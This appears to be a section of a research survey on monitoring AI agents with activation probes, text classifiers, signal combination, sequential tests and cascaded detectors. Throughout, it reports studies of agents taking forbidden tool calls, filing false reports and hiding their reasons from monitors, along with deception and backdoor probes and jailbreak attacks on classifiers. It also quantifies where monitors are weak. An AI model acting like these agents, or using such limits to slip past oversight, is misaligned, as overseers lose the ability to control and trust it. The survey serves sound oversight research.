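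Two further results support this explanation. A linear probe applied just before the reply beat the refusal by 8 points when trained on 100 prompts of each kind. When trained on 2,000 of each kind, it did 2.5 points worse than the refusal, and its Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12. More examples of harm should have improved a probe that detected harm, but here they seem to have made the probe track the refusal decision less closely, and tracking that decision was what made it useful.

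The researchers had also counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. Another language model reviewed 135 replies that had been counted as answers to harmful prompts, and it found harmful help in only 13. Many of the rest were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. Part of Latent Guard's gain is therefore an improvement on the phrase list rather than on the model's own behavior. The size of that part is unclear because the review did not focus on the replies that Latent Guard flagged. Mishra and colleagues read the openings of twelve flagged replies, and three or four complied outright.

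A score that copies the refusal decision is a poor check on the model, because it will be low whenever the model is fully willing to help with something harmful. But the early forecast of unauthorized actions benefits from tracking the agent's plan, because the overseer wants to know what the agent will do. This forecast is useful if it comes early enough and the text does not give the same warning.

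Activations had one clear advantage over text at the end of the request. On harmful prompts wrapped in a persuasive argument, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a classifier using sentence embeddings, and the probe did better in all 15 models. The probe needed 2,000 training examples of each kind to do this.

### How much activations add to a strong baseline

A probe that is worse overall than a text detector can still help if it makes different mistakes, so comparing the two does not fully answer the question. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much AUROC changed when they added a probe's score to a baseline. The baseline combined the prompt, the answer, its length and format, the probabilities the model gave its tokens, and the agreement between repeated answers.

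Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, did two cybersecurity tasks. In one, they had to recall the official identifiers of attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a nonexistent identifier. The other was a multiple-choice test.

| Task and model | Baseline | Activations alone | Both | Gain | Share of baseline's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
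| Identifiers, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Identifiers, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.0289 | 16% |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.0596 | 24% |

All four gains are statistically significant, but the largest is 37 times the smallest. Used alone, the activations performed best on the identifier task, where they added least to the text, so a probe's own AUROC is a poor guide to how much it will add. On that task, the identifiers in Qwen's answers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983.

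The last column is the gain divided by the gap between the baseline and a perfect AUROC, which is Garg's measure with the ceiling set at 1. It equals the net share of the baseline's wrongly ordered pairs that adding the activations corrects. The four results are much closer together by this measure, and even the gain of 0.0016 corrects about one wrongly ordered pair in seven.

The gain also depends on how complete the baseline is. Llama usually explained its choice in the multiple-choice test, and when the researchers added the full explanation to the baseline, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Removing the token probabilities and repeated answers from the baseline increased the gain, although the combined detector then performed worse. An overseer who has only a transcript would therefore probably gain more from activations than the table suggests.

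The gain also depends on the type of probe. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network reduced the gain from 0.029 to 0.0045, which was no longer significant.

### Text and activations at different moments of an agent's task

Fayyazi and colleagues compared their probes with two text detectors at several moments. One is the word-frequency classifier, trained on the same development episodes as the probes. The other is a language model that reads the history and the agent's reasoning but is given no training examples. The table gives the AUROCs.

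| Moment and comparison | Probe | Text classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after reading the prohibition | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Before the forbidden call, against other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Before the forbidden call, against the same action where it is allowed | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| Before the forbidden call, against both | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| Before a possibly false report, no special instruction | 0.674 | 0.759 | 0.654 |
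| Before a possibly false report, agent told to keep permissions out of its reasoning | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.652 |

The early lead over the text classifier is 0.034 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.060), and the lead over the language model is 0.065 (0.010 to 0.121). The second lead is larger than the difference in the table because the researchers ran the language model on only about a third of the episodes and compared the two detectors on those. Both leads are significant after correction for the number of tests.

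The internal signal's lead disappears once the agent starts to write its plan. Two actions before a violation, text was ahead by 0.05. Just before the forbidden call, the two were about level overall, though the language model was slightly but significantly ahead. Text was particularly good at distinguishing a forbidden action from the same action when it was allowed, which makes sense because the transcript includes whether the agent has permission.

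The last two rows suggest that activations are most useful when an agent conceals its reasons. When the agent was told to keep permissions out of its reasoning, the probe beat the language model by 0.157 (0.007 to 0.283). However, the language model did no worse than it had without the instruction. The gap came from the probe doing better, perhaps because the instruction made the intention to conceal more prominent in the activations.

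The probe's lead over the trained text classifier in that row is only 0.031, with an interval from −0.063 to 0.134. A combination of several probes had a clearer lead of 0.093, but that comparison used 32 false reports and was not preregistered. These results support using activations alongside a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, but they do not show that a trained text classifier would miss what the probe finds.

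### Four checks, applied to the 0.58 signal

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) is a set of tests for whether internal signals lead to better decisions. The paper proposes four checks to make before claiming that such a signal helps. Two of the experiments gave quite different results on these checks.

In the first, Qwen2.5-7B judged whether requests such as deleting a file were within a user's permissions, and the overseer could block 10% of requests and refer another 10% for review. Each score was multiplied by the severity of the requested action. The average loss, where lower is better, was 2.16 with a probe, 2.03 with a text classifier, and 1.74 with the probabilities the model gave to the answers "block" and "allow". The probe was unnecessary because those probabilities did practically as well as perfect knowledge.

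The second experiment tested ways to find backdoors hidden in computer programs. With backdoors in 1% of programs and enough time to audit 2%, the best activation probe missed 2.7 of about 15 backdoors on average. A text classifier that used only patterns of words and characters missed 9.1, and a detector using the model's own suspicion ratings missed 9.2. The activations added a great deal, at least compared with this simple kind of text classifier.

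For the early forecast, the four checks give these results:

1. **Does the model's output already suffice?** This remains open. The agent has written nothing since reading the prohibition. Running it onward many times from that moment would estimate the violation rate directly, at some expense, but the published comparison has no baseline of this kind.
2. **Does the input already suffice?** Not with the text detectors tried so far, but the margin is thin. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, switching from word frequencies to sentence embeddings raised the text classifier's AUROC from 0.75 to about 0.80. A similar improvement here would erase the probe's lead of 0.034.
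3. **Does the signal remain when nobody asks the model for a verdict?** Yes. The agents were doing their ordinary tasks, and the probe read their activations without asking them to judge anything. This check matters because the best place to read can change between models. In the backdoor test, activations recorded without a request for a verdict worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, and activations recorded with one worked better on Qwen3.5-9B.
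4. **Does it work under the intended policy?** The published figures do not settle this, because they are AUROCs. Under the normal model with a 1% false-alarm rate, the text classifier would catch 15 of every 1,000 violations, against the probe's 21.

Catching six more violations in every 1,000 is a small gain, but the true difference could be larger or smaller. To find out, researchers could train a stronger text classifier on the same development episodes and measure how many violations it catches at a 1% false-alarm rate, with and without the probe's score.

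## Can weak signals be combined into a strong one?

Under the normal model, averaging 67 signals that each have an AUROC of 0.58 gives a detector with an AUROC of 0.95, as long as their errors are independent. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the detector's AUROC cannot exceed about 0.74, however many signals are averaged.

### What averaging gains

Suppose an overseer has k signals with the same separation d, each scaled so that its scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Averaging the signals leaves the distance between the mean scores of bad and harmless episodes at d, but it reduces the noise. If the signals are independent within each class, the average has a variance of 1/k and a standard deviation of 1/√k. Measured in these smaller standard deviations, the separation is

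d√k.

Independence within each class means that one signal's score does not help predict another's among harmless episodes or among bad ones. An AUROC of 0.95 requires a separation of 2.33, which is 8.15 times that of the signal with an AUROC of 0.58. Since 8.15² is 66.4, the overseer needs 67 signals.

Real signals usually share some noise. Two probes may both give higher scores to long tasks, for example. If every two signals have a correlation of ρ within each class, the variance of the average is (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, and the separation becomes

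d√(k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

As k grows, the fraction under the root approaches 1/ρ, so the separation can never exceed d/√ρ. This limit comes from the noise that all the signals share, which has variance ρ. Averaging cancels the noise specific to each signal but leaves the shared noise unchanged.

The table gives the AUROC of the average when each signal has an AUROC of 0.58.

| Correlation | 5 signals | 10 signals | 67 signals | Unlimited |
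|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Even when the correlation between signals is 0.1, averaging an unlimited number of them catches only 7.7% of bad episodes at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 2.1% for one signal.

The early forecast of unauthorized actions has less room for improvement than the table suggests. Fayyazi and colleagues already averaged probes from five depths of the model to reach 0.58. If most agents had not yet decided what to do, accurate probes would all be measuring the same slight inclination, so combining them would add little. Even a perfect reading of the agent's state at that moment might score only about 0.59, and no combination of signals from that moment could do better.

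### How much do real errors overlap?

The best measurements of shared errors come from language models that read text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and a model's answer counted as an error when it differed from the majority label. The average correlation between the errors of a pair of models was 0.39.

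Kohli puts this number into k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), the fraction under the root above, and finds that the nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar models could never raise that figure above 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the panel did 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points worse than its best member. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for panels of models that judge other models' answers.

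Other tasks show even more overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. By Kohli's formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

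Choosing more accurate models to combine may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are more strongly correlated than those of less accurate models.

These figures describe wrong answers, so they do not apply exactly to probe scores. But several probes on one model read activations from the same computation, so they have at least as many sources of shared noise as models from different companies. If nine probes, each with an AUROC of 0.58, had the correlation Kohli measured, averaging their scores would give an AUROC of 0.62.

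### Weights that cancel noise

When all the signals are equally good and equally correlated, the plain average is the best weighted sum. When they differ, other weights can do better. For two signals with separations d₁ and d₂ and a correlation of ρ, the best weighted sum has a separation d given by

d² = (d₁² − 2ρd₁d₂ + d₂²)/(1 − ρ²).

Suppose an overseer has a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 and adds an independent signal with an AUROC of 0.58. The combined AUROC is 0.951 with the best weights but only 0.90 with equal weights, because the weak signal then contributes as much noise as the strong one and far less information.

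The formula also shows that a signal can help even if it can't detect bad episodes on its own. Setting d₂ to zero gives d = d₁/√(1 − ρ²). Suppose that the probe's score has a correlation of 0.9 with episode length, but bad and harmless episodes are equally long on average. Length alone then has an AUROC of 0.5. Subtracting 0.9 times the standardized length from the probe's standardized score removes most of its noise and raises the AUROC from 0.58 to 0.68. Averaging the two would instead lower the AUROC to 0.54. Subtracting the score of a matched reference run, as in the paired experiments, also helps because it removes noise that the two runs share.

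The text classifier, with an AUROC of 0.546, is an obvious second signal for the early forecast. If its errors were independent of the probe's, the best combination of the two would reach an AUROC of 0.592. If the errors had a correlation of about 0.57, adding the classifier would not improve on the probe alone.

To find the best weights, an overseer has to know how the signals vary together and how far each one shifts in bad episodes. The overseer can estimate the correlations from harmless episodes, if bad episodes have similar ones, but needs labelled bad episodes to estimate the shifts. With ten labelled bad episodes, the standard error of each estimated shift is about 1/√10, or 0.32 standard deviations, which is larger than the whole separation of the signal with an AUC of 0.58.

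Fitting weights to a small number of bad episodes can work worse than averaging the signals equally. Ten independent signals, each with an AUROC of 0.58, have a combined AUROC of 0.74 when averaged. If the overseer instead weights each signal by its estimated shift, the combined AUROC is about 0.67 when the shifts are estimated from ten bad episodes and about 0.71 with 40. Matching the plain average takes several hundred bad episodes.

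*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compared fitted and equal weights on real agents. A small Llama model served simulated airline and retail customers, and the researchers looked for runs in which it failed without a crash or error message, mostly by giving up and handing the customer to a human. They used three signals: how far the agent's activations were from those in successful runs, how far its text was from the text in those runs, and whether a tool had returned an error.

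On 165 runs, combining the three signals barely improved on using the text alone. The text alone had an AUROC of 0.857, and the activations alone had 0.842. Adding the three signals with equal weights gave 0.859, and fitting the weights to labelled failures gave 0.862. These figures are all somewhat optimistic because the researchers compared each successful run with a reference that included it. When they excluded that run from the reference, the equal-weight combination fell to 0.813 and the text alone to 0.805.

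Equal weights were safe here because the two main signals were about equally good. When a different model wrote the customers' messages, the text signal's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation signal's rose from 0.781 to 0.810. Under the normal-distribution model with independent errors, adding those two scores with equal weights would give an AUROC of about 0.76, which is worse than the activations alone, and an overseer without labelled failures might not notice.

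The study also shows that removing supposed noise can remove useful information. On a larger set of 660 runs, failing runs tended to be longer, and length alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.640. Removing the effect of length from the activation score lowered its AUROC from 0.787 to 0.679, because length was partly a symptom of failure in these runs.

Kohli tried two established ways of weighting the judges' votes, and they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme could do much better. The experiment does not support a claim that strong, because neither method uses the correlations between judges, which noise cancellation requires.

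### Screening for Down's syndrome

Prenatal screening shows that combining imperfect signals can work very well. *Multi-marker testing for cancer* (Schneider and Mizejewski, 2007) recounts its history. Doctors first relied on the mother's age. In the mid-1980s, adding two substances measured in her blood raised the detection rate from below 40% to around 50–55%. Two decades later, combining more markers detected 90–95% of affected pregnancies in a large study.

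*A Retrospective Analysis Of Different Contingent Screening Models For Fetal Down Syndrome* describes the usual calculation, which multiplies the odds of Down's syndrome at the mother's age by a likelihood ratio. That ratio comes from two overlapping normal distributions of the marker values, one for affected pregnancies and one for unaffected ones. This is the normal model with fitted distributions, and it requires many confirmed cases of both kinds.

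The combined first-trimester test uses the mother's age, two blood markers and an ultrasound measurement of fluid at the back of the fetus's neck. According to *Prediction of Pregnancy Complications With Maternal Biochemical Markers Used in Down Syndrome*, it detects about 85% of Down syndrome cases at a 5% false-positive rate. Under the normal model, that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.97. If the four inputs were independent and equally good, each would need an AUROC of about 0.83. Reaching 0.97 with independent signals that each have an AUROC of 0.58 would take 88 of them, so the test's inputs are individually much stronger than the early forecast.

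The prenatal markers also come from different sources. A hormone level in the mother's blood and a measurement on an ultrasound image have fewer sources of error in common than two readings of one model's activations. *Prenatal Screening Using Maternal Markers* reports a prediction that adding one ultrasound measurement, the thickness of the skin at the fetus's neck, would raise the detection rate of a test based on two blood markers by 12%. In *Expanded conventional first trimester screening*, Carmichael, Liu and colleagues (2017) combined five blood markers with two ultrasound markers and reported a detection rate of 98% at 1.2% false positives. They calculated those rates from normal curves fitted to samples from 34 affected and 331 unaffected pregnancies, so the exact figures depend on the tails of the curves.

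Even this successful screening test produces mostly false alarms. Down's syndrome affects about one baby in 800, so with a detection rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%, about one in 48 positive results is correct. The screening is useful because a more accurate test can then check the positive results.

### Combining alarms with AND and OR

Sometimes an overseer has only the detectors' alarms, not the underlying scores. With two detectors, an AND rule raises an alarm when both do, and an OR rule raises one when either does. If the detectors are independent within each class (bad episodes and good ones) and have detection rates p₁ and p₂, the AND rule detects a fraction p₁p₂ of bad episodes and the OR rule detects 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The same formulas give the combined false-alarm rates when p₁ and p₂ are the detectors' false-alarm rates.

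To compare the rules fairly, the final false-alarm rate must be the same for each. It is always 1% in the table, so the AND rule can use loose thresholds, while the OR rule needs strict ones. Each detector has an AUROC of 0.58. In the third column, each detector's advantage over chance is spread over all bad episodes, as in the normal model. In the last column, each detector perfectly identifies a different 16% of bad episodes and scores the rest at random.

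| Rule | False-alarm rate of each detector | Detected, advantage spread out | Detected, different 16% recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 2.1% | 17% |
| AND | 10% | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| OR | 0.5% | 2.2% | 33% |

When the advantage is spread out, averaging the scores gives a detection rate of 2.7%, higher than either the OR rule or the AND rule. When the detectors specialize, the OR rule nearly doubles the detection rate, while the AND rule loses most of it.

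Deception may be closer to the second case. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested 2,000 deception probes and found that the best single probe raised the AUROC by 0.032 over a baseline, whereas picking a different probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is optimistic because the researchers picked the probes after seeing the results. But on synthetic data, probes chosen in advance for a known type of deception also often beat the baseline. An overseer who does not know which type to expect could run several probes and flag a response if any of them flags it.

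Combining signals can disappoint, as Naagarajan and Streif's data show. They set the thresholds for activations and text so that each flagged about 10% of successful runs (two of 21). Of the 144 failures, both signals flagged 62, only the activations flagged 18, only the text flagged 28, and neither flagged 36. Requiring both signals to flag a run would therefore catch 62 failures, while requiring at least one would catch 108. If the signals had been independent among failures, both would have missed only 24, and the counts imply a correlation of 0.35 between their alarms.

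The OR rule would also produce between two and four false alarms, depending on how many the two signals share. With its threshold loosened to allow four false alarms, the text signal alone caught 113 failures. Unless the two signals' false alarms overlapped, the overseer would have done slightly better by loosening the text threshold than by adding a second signal.

An AND rule, which requires two detectors to agree, can look better than it is for a similar reason. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) used an internal feature and a handwritten grammar rule to monitor which person's name the small model GPT-2 was about to write. The feature alone had false-alarm rates of 1% to 4%, and the AND rule removed all the false alarms without missing any real cases. But the grammar rule alone made no mistakes on these tests, so the feature added nothing. When Munigety assumed the grammar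 rule would fail on 5% of real queries, the AND rule missed cases that the feature alone would have caught.

### Evidence that builds up over an episode

A monitor can also add up weak evidence over the steps of an episode. The standard way to do so is the sequential probability ratio test, from Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. After each step, the monitor calculates how much more likely the new score x would be in a bad episode than in a harmless one, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. Under the normal model, the amount added is

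d·x − d²/2.

The total rises by an average of d²/2 per step in a bad episode and falls by the same average amount in a harmless one. For the 0.58 signal, this is about 0.04 per step.

Let α be the accepted false-alarm rate and β the accepted share of bad episodes missed. The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds log((1 − β)/α) and declares the episode harmless when the total drops below log(β/(1 − α)). With α at 1% and β at 10%, the monitor needs about 94 steps on average to decide in a bad episode and 55 in a harmless one. A test with a fixed number of steps would need 160. *AgentAssay* (2026), which applies the method to testing agents, cites a theorem that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average.

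Declaring an episode harmless is risky, since an agent may start to misbehave later. A monitor can instead keep watching and raise an alarm when the product of the likelihood ratios exceeds 1/α. If the ratios are correct, the probability of a false alarm in a harmless episode is at most α, however long it runs. With α at 1%, the 0.58 signal takes about 113 steps on average to raise an alarm if the episode is bad from the start.

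The running total is slow to reveal problems that start late. After 200 harmless steps it stands at about −8, and it takes another 200 bad steps to return to zero. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) method solves this by resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM to catch slow drift, in which no single step looks unusual enough to raise an alarm. It sets the alarm threshold using healthy episodes, which is sensible because the limit of 1/α no longer guarantees the false-alarm rate once the total can reset.

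Wald's savings hold for independent observations, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis*, but the steps of an agent's episode are seldom independent. A task that happens to produce slightly high scores produces them at every step, and a monitor that assumes independence treats each one as new evidence. If the correlation between any two steps is 0.1, such a monitor raises an alarm within 100 steps in at least 18% of harmless episodes, instead of the intended 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, it does so in at least 33%.

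Correcting the threshold restores the false-alarm rate but doesn't recover the lost information. When all steps share the same noise, combining steps has the same ceiling as combining probes, d/√ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5 even an infinitely long episode gives an AUROC of 0.61. If the correlation instead fades with distance, so that it is 0.5 between neighbouring steps, 0.25 between steps two apart, and so on, there is no ceiling, and evidence builds up at about a third of the rate it would if the steps were independent.

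Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, avoid assuming independence. For each step t, they train a classifier on all the scores up to t to estimate g, the probability that the agent will succeed. The likelihood ratio for the whole sequence so far is then

(1 − g)/g × (share of successful episodes)/(share of failed episodes).

To set the threshold, they record the highest ratio in each successful calibration episode and apply the same kind of order-statistic rule that Gao uses. Errors in the estimated ratios can reduce detection, but the guarantee on false alarms still holds.

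The researchers tested this on ordinary task failures, using scores from separate models that rated each step. They set a 40% limit on false alarms for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The method caught 78% of failures with an actual false-alarm rate of 31%, while applying the same threshold rule to the raw scores caught 36% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 12%. Under the normal model, these results correspond to AUROCs of about 0.82 and 0.72, so adding up the evidence seems to have helped after allowing for the different false-alarm rates. The classifiers need labelled failures, and a few hundred calibration episodes were enough in these experiments. But few overseers could work with a false-alarm rate of 31%, and a limit of 1% would be a much harder test.

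### A cheap detector in front of a costly one

A cascade uses a detector that needs little compute to decide which episodes a more compute-intensive detector examines. The first stage can raise many false alarms because they only use extra computing time, but a bad episode that it misses never reaches the second stage. The table shows how many harmless episodes the first stage must pass on to keep most of the bad ones, under the normal model.

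| AUROC of first stage | Harmless passed on, keeping 90% of bad | Harmless passed on, keeping 99% of bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 84% | 98% |
| 0.75 | 63% | 92% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 15% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 2.2% | 17% |

When the 0.58 signal screens episodes first, the second detector still has to examine 84% of the harmless ones, and the cascade misses a tenth of the harmful ones. If the episodes were screened at random, the second detector would have to examine 90% of the harmless ones for the cascade to miss the same share of harmful ones.

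A strong first stage can greatly reduce the compute needed for screening. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version used two language models, the first about a third the size of the second. The smaller model screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one, but it accounted for about 77% of the total compute. The researchers therefore replaced it with a linear probe on Claude's activations, which requires almost no additional compute.

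They also found that the probe improved the final decision. On about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system, with each detector set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probe did almost as well as the larger of the two separate models. A weighted average of the probe's score and that model's score did much better than either alone, whereas combining the two separate models gave only a modest gain. The probe's scores also had a lower rank correlation with the larger model's scores than the two models' scores had with each other. The researchers tuned the weights on the test data, which could have inflated the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

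In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a language model, and the system decides whether to refuse using a weighted sum of both scores. Over a month of monitoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of requests, so its false-alarm rate cannot have been much higher than that. It used about one fortieth as much compute as running a large classifier on every exchange. The version with two language models had flagged slightly less, 0.036%, but used eight times as much compute as the final system.

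Cunningham and colleagues also report the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities of any system they tested, one in 198,000 attempts. The two-model cascade had five in 569,000, which is equivalent to about 1.7 in 198,000. The difference could easily be chance, so this is only weak evidence of an improvement. The savings are much better established, but they depend on a strong probe. A signal with an AUROC of 0.58 that escalated 5.5% of harmless traffic would escalate only 9.5% of the bad episodes.

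A cascade can gain from a second stage that is worse than the first. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to recognize conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language model caught 55%. Their cascade took the conversations with probe scores closest to the median, had a language model score them too, and averaged the two scores. The cascade did better than either component alone, even when the language model had a billion parameters and did worse than the probe, presumably because the two made different mistakes.

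That routing rule would not work as well in ordinary monitoring. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score fell where the scores of high-stakes and other conversations overlapped. If one episode in 1,000 is bad, the median falls in the middle of the harmless scores, and the rule would send the language model clearly harmless episodes.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds instead. Their cascade accepts requests with a probe score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of requests gave a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy. With the 0.58 signal, the two groups' scores overlap almost everywhere,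 so nearly every episode would need to go to the language model.

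## Which decisions can a weak signal improve?

An alarm is useful only if it leads the overseer to a better decision than they would have made without it. Whether it can do so depends on how rare the bad behaviour is and how harmful a missed bad episode is compared with a false alarm.

### When is it worth acting?

Suppose that acting on an episode means stopping the agent until somebody has checked its work. Let C be the cost of doing this when the episode is harmless, and L the loss it prevents when the episode is bad. If the episode is bad with probability p, acting costs (1 − p) × C on average and saves p × L. It is worth acting when the saving is larger, which means when

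p/(1 − p) > C/L, or equivalently p > C/(C + L).

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for doctors, gives the same threshold for treating a patient who may not have the disease. Antibiotics for pneumonia are safe and effective, so a doctor may reasonably prescribe them even when the probability of pneumonia is below 10%.

If one episode in 1,000 is bad, the odds are 1 to 999. An overseer with no signal should then act on every episode if a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm, and otherwise on none. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an alarm from the signal with an AUROC of 0.58 multiplies the odds by 2.06, which makes them 1 to 484. The absence of an alarm multiplies them by 0.989, which makes them 1 to 1,010. The signal therefore affects the decision only if a miss is between 484 and 1,010 times as bad as a false alarm. The overseer should ignore the alarms below that range and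 act on every episode above it.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best policy without the signal | Best policy with the signal | Expected cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Never act | Never act | 0 |
| 700 | Never act | Act on alarms | 0.6% |
| 999 | Either | Act on alarms | 1.1% |
| 2,000 | Always act | Always act | 0 |

The signal helps most at the break-even point, where a miss is as bad as 999 false alarms, but even there it reduces expected loss by only 1.1%, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. A lower threshold would reduce it by up to 11%, but the overseer would have to act on 44% of harmless episodes. If a miss is half or twice as bad as at the break-even point, even the best threshold reduces expected loss by only about 0.1%. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 and a 1% false-alarm rate affects the decision whenever a miss is as bad as 20 to about 1,980 false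 alarms, and it reduces expected loss by 49% at the break-even point.

Doctors face the same problem with tests. According to the primer, a patient with typical angina has a 90% probability of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises that to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most doctors would start treatment at well below 76%, so the test would not change what they do. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives the range of probabilities in which a test is worth doing. The doctor should withhold treatment below that range and treat above it, without testing in either case.

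An overseer often has several possible responses, such as keeping a detailed log, asking for a review or shutting the agent down. Each has different downsides, so the range in which the signal matters also differs. An alarm might justify a review even when it falls far short of justifying a shutdown.

### Does a catastrophic loss justify acting on any signal?

If a miss would be harmful enough, the overseer should act on every episode, with or without evidence from a signal. Suppose that one episode in 100,000 leads to a catastrophe as bad as a billion false alarms. The expected harm from leaving an episode alone is then equal to about 10,000 false alarms, while the harm from acting on it is equal to one. Acting only on the 0.58 signal's alarms would miss 979 of every 1,000 catastrophes.

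People who find it absurd to stop every agent may be assuming that the disruption grows with the number stopped. Stopping one agent causes a delay, while stopping all of them ends the service. If the overseer can act on only 1% of episodes, the size of the loss is the reason to act on the full 1%, and the signal can help only with choosing which episodes.

The range in which the signal matters is also narrow. Its upper end is only about 2.1 times its lower end, whereas estimates of a catastrophe's probability can differ by factors of thousands. If an overseer faced many decisions whose cost ratios were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over four orders of magnitude, about 8% of them would fall within the range.

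### Blocking actions

A weak signal is hard to use for blocking because every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. The early forecast has the advantage that violations are fairly common where it applies (2% to 13% of ordinary runs). At 2%, stopping the agent when there is an alarm and letting it continue otherwise makes sense only if a violation is 24 to 50 times as harmful as a wrongful stop. At 13%, the range is 3.2 to 6.8 times.

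Among 1,000 agents with a 2% violation rate, the alarms would wrongly stop about ten agents and prevent an average of 0.4 of the 20 violations. If violations are harmful enough to justify more intervention, the overseer can require approval for the next important action of every agent that has just read a prohibition. This requires a way to recognize prohibitions, which the forecast also needs.

A later reading, taken just before a tool call, is much better suited to blocking. Fayyazi and colleagues set a threshold at which the probe flagged 84% to 98% of violations and 7% to 14% of the same kinds of action when they were allowed. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a violation by at least 6. The overseer gets less warning than from an early reading, but blocking the action still prevents the harm because the action has not yet happened.

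### Choosing which episodes to review

Many teams have a fixed number of reviewers who will read some episodes regardless of the signal. The overseer then only has to decide which episodes the reviewers read, so the cost ratio no longer matters. Any signal that ranks bad episodes somewhat higher than good ones improves on choosing at random.

The table shows what share of the bad episodes reviewers would see if they read the highest-scoring episodes, assuming the normal model and rare bad behaviour. If they chose episodes at random, they would see the same share of the bad episodes as of all episodes.

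| Share of episodes reviewed | AUROC 0.58 | AUROC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 50% |
| 5% | 8.7% | 75% |
| 10% | 16% | 85% |
| 20% | 29% | 93% |

Suppose agents complete 100,000 episodes a day, 100 of them bad, and the team can review 1,000. If reviewers recognize every bad episode they read, they will find an average of one a day by selecting episodes at random and about two by using the 0.58 signal. The team would have to double in size to find as many without the signal. This gain takes very little computation, but about 98 bad episodes a day still go unread.

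*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a stronger ranking. Its models, built from health records, had AUROCs of 0.851 for suicide attempts and 0.861 for suicide deaths. The 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores accounted for 43% of later attempts and 48% of deaths. The normal model predicts about 42% and 46%, close to the observed figures.

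The team should still review some episodes at random. Otherwise it cannot estimate how common the behaviour is, and it may never discover a kind of misbehaviour that the probe scores low. With a weak signal, random review causes the team to miss few additional bad episodes. If the team reviews 1% of episodes, half chosen for their high scores and half at random, it sees 1.6% of the bad episodes, compared with 2.1% if it chooses them all by score.

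### Comparing models or time periods

A signal that reveals little about one episode can reveal more about the average of many. If every episode in one group is bad and every episode in another is harmless, the average scores differ by d, which is 0.29 standard deviations for the 0.58 signal. If only a share q of the first group is bad, the difference shrinks to q × d. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 0.05 level, each group needs about

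n = 15.7/(q × d)²

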